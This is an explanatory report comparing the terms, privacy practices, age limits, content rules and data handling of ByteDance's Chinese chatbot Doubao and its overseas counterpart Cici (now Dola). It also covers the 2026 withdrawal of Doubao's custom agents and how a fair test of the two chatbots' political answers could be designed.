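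The new rules explain the closure better than the "product function adjustment" that ByteDance cited. Alibaba ended the equivalent function in Qianwen on the same date, the day the measures took effect. ByteDance also told Doubao users that they could create new agents in Maoxiang (猫箱), its separate app for AI characters. The company was evidently still willing to offer such characters, but no longer in its general assistant. Keeping them in one specialised app makes it easier to apply age checks and companion rules without imposing them on people who use the general assistant for other tasks.

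Cost may also have been a factor. Running agents with separate memories takes storage and computing power, and ByteDance had launched Doubao's paid tier only nine days before the notice. But cost alone doesn't explain why two competitors chose the same closing date.

Users had until 15 October to view and save their agents' data in Doubao. Reports differ on what would happen to the data after that. 陶凤 and 王天逸 (2026), in *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能*, wrote that the platform would clear (清理) all of it. According to the notice, as reported by IT之家 and in 第一财经's *豆包：智能体功能将于7月15日下线* (2026), Doubao would handle the data under its privacy policy, and users would no longer be able to view or restore it in the app. ByteDance did not promise deletion in that passage. The two reports of the notice agree almost word for word, so "clear" looks like a journalist's paraphrase.

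Data that a user can't open may still exist on the company's servers, which matters to anyone who told an agent about an illness or a marriage. The Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to delete personal information on its own initiative when it stops providing the product or service. ByteDance could argue that the service is Doubao as a whole, which continues, but it would still need a lawful purpose for keeping conversations with agents that no longer exist.

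Users had good reason to object to the arrangements. Saving months of conversation by screenshot is slow, and exporting the text does not restore a character that remembers the conversation. The notice offered new agents in Maoxiang but no way to transfer old ones. Doubao's users still had three months after the closure to save their records, whereas Qianwen users lost access on 15 July itself.

Moving to Maoxiang also meant accepting different terms. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of romantic AI platforms' policies, found an opt-out from model training on only three platforms, including Maoxiang. It argues that the platforms' perpetual rights to use content defeat the purpose of opting out. That conclusion is too strong for personal information, because a copyright licence can't remove the legal right to withdraw consent. The argument is stronger for invented characters, whose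 biographies may contain no personal information.

A former Doubao user can ask Chuntian Zhiyun for a copy of an agent's conversations. If the company still holds them, the user can then request their deletion and ask whether they were used for training while the model-improvement setting was on.

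## How Doubao's terms differ from Cici's

ByteDance renamed Cici, its chatbot for users outside mainland China, in late 2025. In the App Store's *Dola* listing, the developer told users that "Cici is now Dola". Design Compass' *ByteDance's new, wildly popular chatbot, Cici* (2025) still used the old name on 20 October, but ByteDance was calling the app Dola by 31 December, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance’s Overseas AI Assistant Dola Surpasses 10 Million Daily Active Users* (2025). The current terms and privacy policy are on a website under the Dola name, and a copy saved from the old Cici site may be out of date.

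The developer is Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., which appears from its name to be a Singapore private company. The App Store's *Cici* listing from 2024 names the same developer, so the company there did not change when the app was renamed. An app's listed developer is usually the company that contracts with users, but the terms of service determine which company does. According to *Dola*, a guide by the British mobile operator Vodafone, the app has no official ByteDance or TikTok branding, so a user could easily accept the terms without realising which group owns it.

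Design Compass reported that Cici was unavailable in China and the United States, and that ByteDance was expanding it in the UK, Mexico and Southeast Asia. Cici is also listed on the Australian App Store. ByteDance said in early 2024 that Cici used OpenAI's models under a Microsoft Azure licence, but the app may use different models now. The choice of model can affect the terms, because a company that licenses a model usually has to pass on some of the supplier's restrictions to its own users.

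### The two services side by side

Evidence on Cici's terms comes from store listings and Vodafone's guide, which omit the documents' dates and most of their clauses. "Not on record" in the table means that the published accounts do not give the clause, though the document may well contain one.

| Subject | Doubao | Cici (now Dola) |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting company | 凤凰网 names Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology as the defendant in users' lawsuits | App Store lists Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. as developer |
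| Governing law and disputes | Clause not on record; 凤凰网 reports a case in the Jiashan county court | Not on record |
| Political and security bans | Article 4 of the Generative AI Measures applies; ByteDance's own list is not on record | Article 4 does not apply to a service closed to the mainland public; Cici's own bans are not on record |
| Other banned content | Article 4 bans violence, obscenity and false information, among other things | Not on record |
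| Labelling of output | The Labelling Measures require explicit and implicit labels | Not on record |
| Rights in output | Not on record | Not on record |
| Training and opt-out | 唐 found training on by default in May 2026, with a switch to refuse | Not on record |
| Data location and sharing | The Personal Information Protection Law requires mainland storage at Doubao's scale; ITBear names Feishu as cloud storage provider | Not on record |
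| Minimum age and guardian consent | Hu reports a guardian's consent for under-14s from March 2024 | Vodafone gives a minimum of 13, and an adult birthdate for UK accounts |
| Notice of changes | Clause not on record; the Personal Information Protection Law requires fresh consent for some changes | Not on record |

The gaps limit what anyone can conclude about the two contracts. They matter less where the law determines the terms, as it does for most of Doubao's political bans and labels.

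### Political content and labels

Under Article 2, the Generative AI Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Their ban on "damaging the national image" could therefore cover a request to Doubao for a satirical poem about a Chinese official, but not the same request to Cici from someone in Manchester. Because this difference comes from Chinese law, it would remain even if ByteDance gave both chatbots the same usage rules.

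Cici may still have political limits. ByteDance could choose to write them into its terms, and the countries where Cici is available have their own speech laws. In Singapore, for example, a 2019 law lets ministers order the correction or removal of false statements that reach people there. Users in different countries may therefore face different restrictions, even if they accepted the same English terms.

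The labelling duties also depend on where people use the content. Suppose the user in Manchester uses Cici to make a video and posts it on Douyin. Because Douyin is a mainland platform, the Labelling Measures require the user to declare that AI made the video, though they don't require Cici's operator to mark the file.

### Characters and companionship

The News International's *ByteDance, Alibaba shut down AI companion features as China tightens rules* (2026) links the end of Doubao's custom agents to China's concern about the emotional dangers of such technology. Vodafone says Cici offers thousands of bots, including ones for learning English and improving social media posts.

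The contrast is smaller than it seems from those two facts. The Humanlike AI Measures would probably not apply to an English tutor even in China, so withdrawing every custom agent from Doubao was ByteDance's own choice. Chinese users can also still create characters in Maoxiang, so ByteDance has separated character creation from its general assistant in China while keeping bots inside the assistant abroad.

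Some people use Cici for company. In 2024 the developer advertised it as a provider of "virtual assistance and friendship" and invited people to chat with it as a friend. One reviewer in the UK App Store wrote that the assistant listened when things were tough, and complained that its name had changed out of nowhere. An Australian reviewer compared talking to it with texting a friend, and missed the smiling face that a logo had replaced. These two reviews show why a change that a company regards as branding can matter to a user, though not how common such attachment is. A clause on notice of changes might not cover a rebrand, since the wording of the contract could stay the same.

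If Cici operated in mainland China, its operator would have to consider whether conversations like these brought the service under the Humanlike AI Measures. Those measures do not apply outside China. Each country's consumer, privacy and online safety laws may apply instead, although most were not written with chatbot friends in mind.

### Age limits

Neither service is consistently stricter about age. Doubao's March 2024 clause lets 12- and 13-year-olds use the chatbot only with a guardian's consent. Cici's official minimum age is 13, and Vodafone mentions no exception for younger children whose parents agree. But 13-year-olds in the UK can't open an account honestly, because users there must give a birthdate that makes them 18 or over.

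That barrier is weak, since a child can type a false date or use the website without logging in. Cici's advertising also works against it. Design Compass found that the campaigns centred on free help with maths problems, an offer that is useful to adults too but bound to attract schoolchildren. It counted more than 400 advertisements in Mexico and dozens more in the UK and the Philippines.

China's Personal Information Protection Law sets its age threshold at 14, which explains Doubao's clause. Cici's official minimum fits UK data protection law, which lets children consent to an online service's use of their data from age 13, but that law does not require users to be 18. The adult birthdate may be a cautious response to the UK's Online Safety Act, which requires services within its scope to protect children from harmful content. If so, it achieves little, because under the Act a service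 must verify or estimate users' ages, not just accept their word, before it can conclude that children can't access it.

Cici's age rating in Apple's App Store is separate from the minimum age in its terms. The 2024 listing rated Cici 17+, a category Apple has since replaced with 16+ and 18+. Developers answer a questionnaire to get a rating, and parents can use the rating to block downloads on a child's phone.

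### Training and access to data

ByteDance trains on Doubao conversations by default but lets users opt out. There is no comparable finding for Cici, but the same default would be easier to defend under UK law than under Chinese law, at least for ordinary conversations. China's Personal Information Protection Law does not let a company rely on its "legitimate interests" alone, which is why Doubao's default raises doubts about consent. UK law lets a company rely on them without asking first if they outweigh the effect on users, who then have a right to object. Health information, such as a photographed blood test, needs a further justification in the UK, commonly the person's explicit consent.

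The UK rules apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK, including one based in Singapore. Cici's privacy notice must identify the company responsible, explain why the company uses the data, name the recipients or the kinds of recipient, and state how long the company keeps the data or how it decides this. A British user can ask for a copy of their conversations, as a Doubao user can under Chinese law.

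Having a developer in Singapore does not prove that Cici's data stays there, and the location of the servers does not determine who can read it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok, another ByteDance service, €530 million in May 2025 over transfers of European users' data to China, which included remote access by staff there. The case does not show that anyone in China can open Cici's conversations, but it does show why the privacy policy's terms on access by other companies in the group matter as well as its terms on storage.

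Chinese law could also apply to Cici's data. The Personal Information Protection Law covers data processing inside China, including foreigners' data, so if a team in Beijing reviewed a British user's chats, both that law and UK law could apply. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, which is the main reason critics worry about access from China. A separate operator abroad reduces this concern only if it controls access to the data in practice.

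The privacy section of the Australian App Store listing also includes data used to track users, Apple's category for data that a developer combines with other companies' data for advertising or shares with data brokers. Developers supply this information themselves to describe the app's practices, so it can help a reader check the privacy policy but can't replace it.

### Paid plans

According to the store listing, a Cici subscription bought through Apple renews automatically unless the user turns renewal off at least 24 hours before the current period ends. Apple charges the account within the last 24 hours of that period, at the rate of the selected plan.

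These conditions come from Apple's subscription system, so they are weak evidence of ByteDance's own choices. Someone who subscribes another way would need to check the terms shown there. Chinese rules on online trading require sellers to remind customers prominently five days before an automatic renewal. This requirement would cover Doubao's plans if they renew automatically.

### What a test of answers could establish

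Terms do not reliably predict answers, because a company can ban a subject but filter it badly, or block questions that its terms allow. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025) tested Doubao alongside DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie, ChatGPT and Claude, choosing the five for their ownership, availability in China and global influence. It used a standard set of prompts across four politically sensitive areas. These included political dissent, with prompts on topics such as Xi Jinping, the Communist Party and Tiananmen Square, and territorial integrity, with prompts on topics such as Taiwanese independence.

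Cici was not among the five, so the study can't provide a score for the two ByteDance chatbots. ChatGPT would be a poor stand-in for Cici, even though Cici once used OpenAI's models, because ByteDance can add its own instructions and filters to a licensed model and may have changed the model since.

A direct test would put the same questions to both chatbots in the same language on the same day, and repeat them because answers vary. If Doubao answered in Chinese and Cici in English, a difference between them might come from the language. The testers would need to record the stage at which each refusal occurred. A service can block a question before it reaches the model or remove a nearly finished answer, and the user may see the same short refusal in both cases. The testers should also count a partial answer that leaves out the killings at Tiananmen separately from a refusal.

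Suppose Cici answered 18 of 20 such questions and Doubao answered 4. The two ByteDance products would be behaving very differently, but the cause could be the model, the filters or both. The result would not show that Cici's terms permit more, or that Chinese law required each of Doubao's 16 refusals.

### Choosing which texts to compare

The known privacy clause for Doubao dates from March 2024, before Cici was renamed Dola. Comparing it with Dola's present policy could make two years of revisions look like a difference between China and the rest of the world. A fair comparison would use policies in force at the same time, such as both from 1 September 2026 or both from March 2024.

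The country matters as much as the date of the terms. Companies often add sections for particular places to a general policy, and Cici's sign-up rules can differ from its official minimum age, as in the UK, where users must enter an adult birthdate. A buyer in Mexico should therefore look for a Mexican supplement or a Spanish version, and check which language prevails if the versions conflict.

The comparison needs the most care where Cici's terms don't mention an activity, because other rules may still restrict it. If the terms don't mention selling pictures, that does not give an illustrator the right to sell one that copies a living artist's character. Copyright law still applies, and a separate community policy may also restrict the sale. Similarly, even if Cici's complete terms didn't ban insulting a head of state, they would not protect a user in a country where doing so is a crime.
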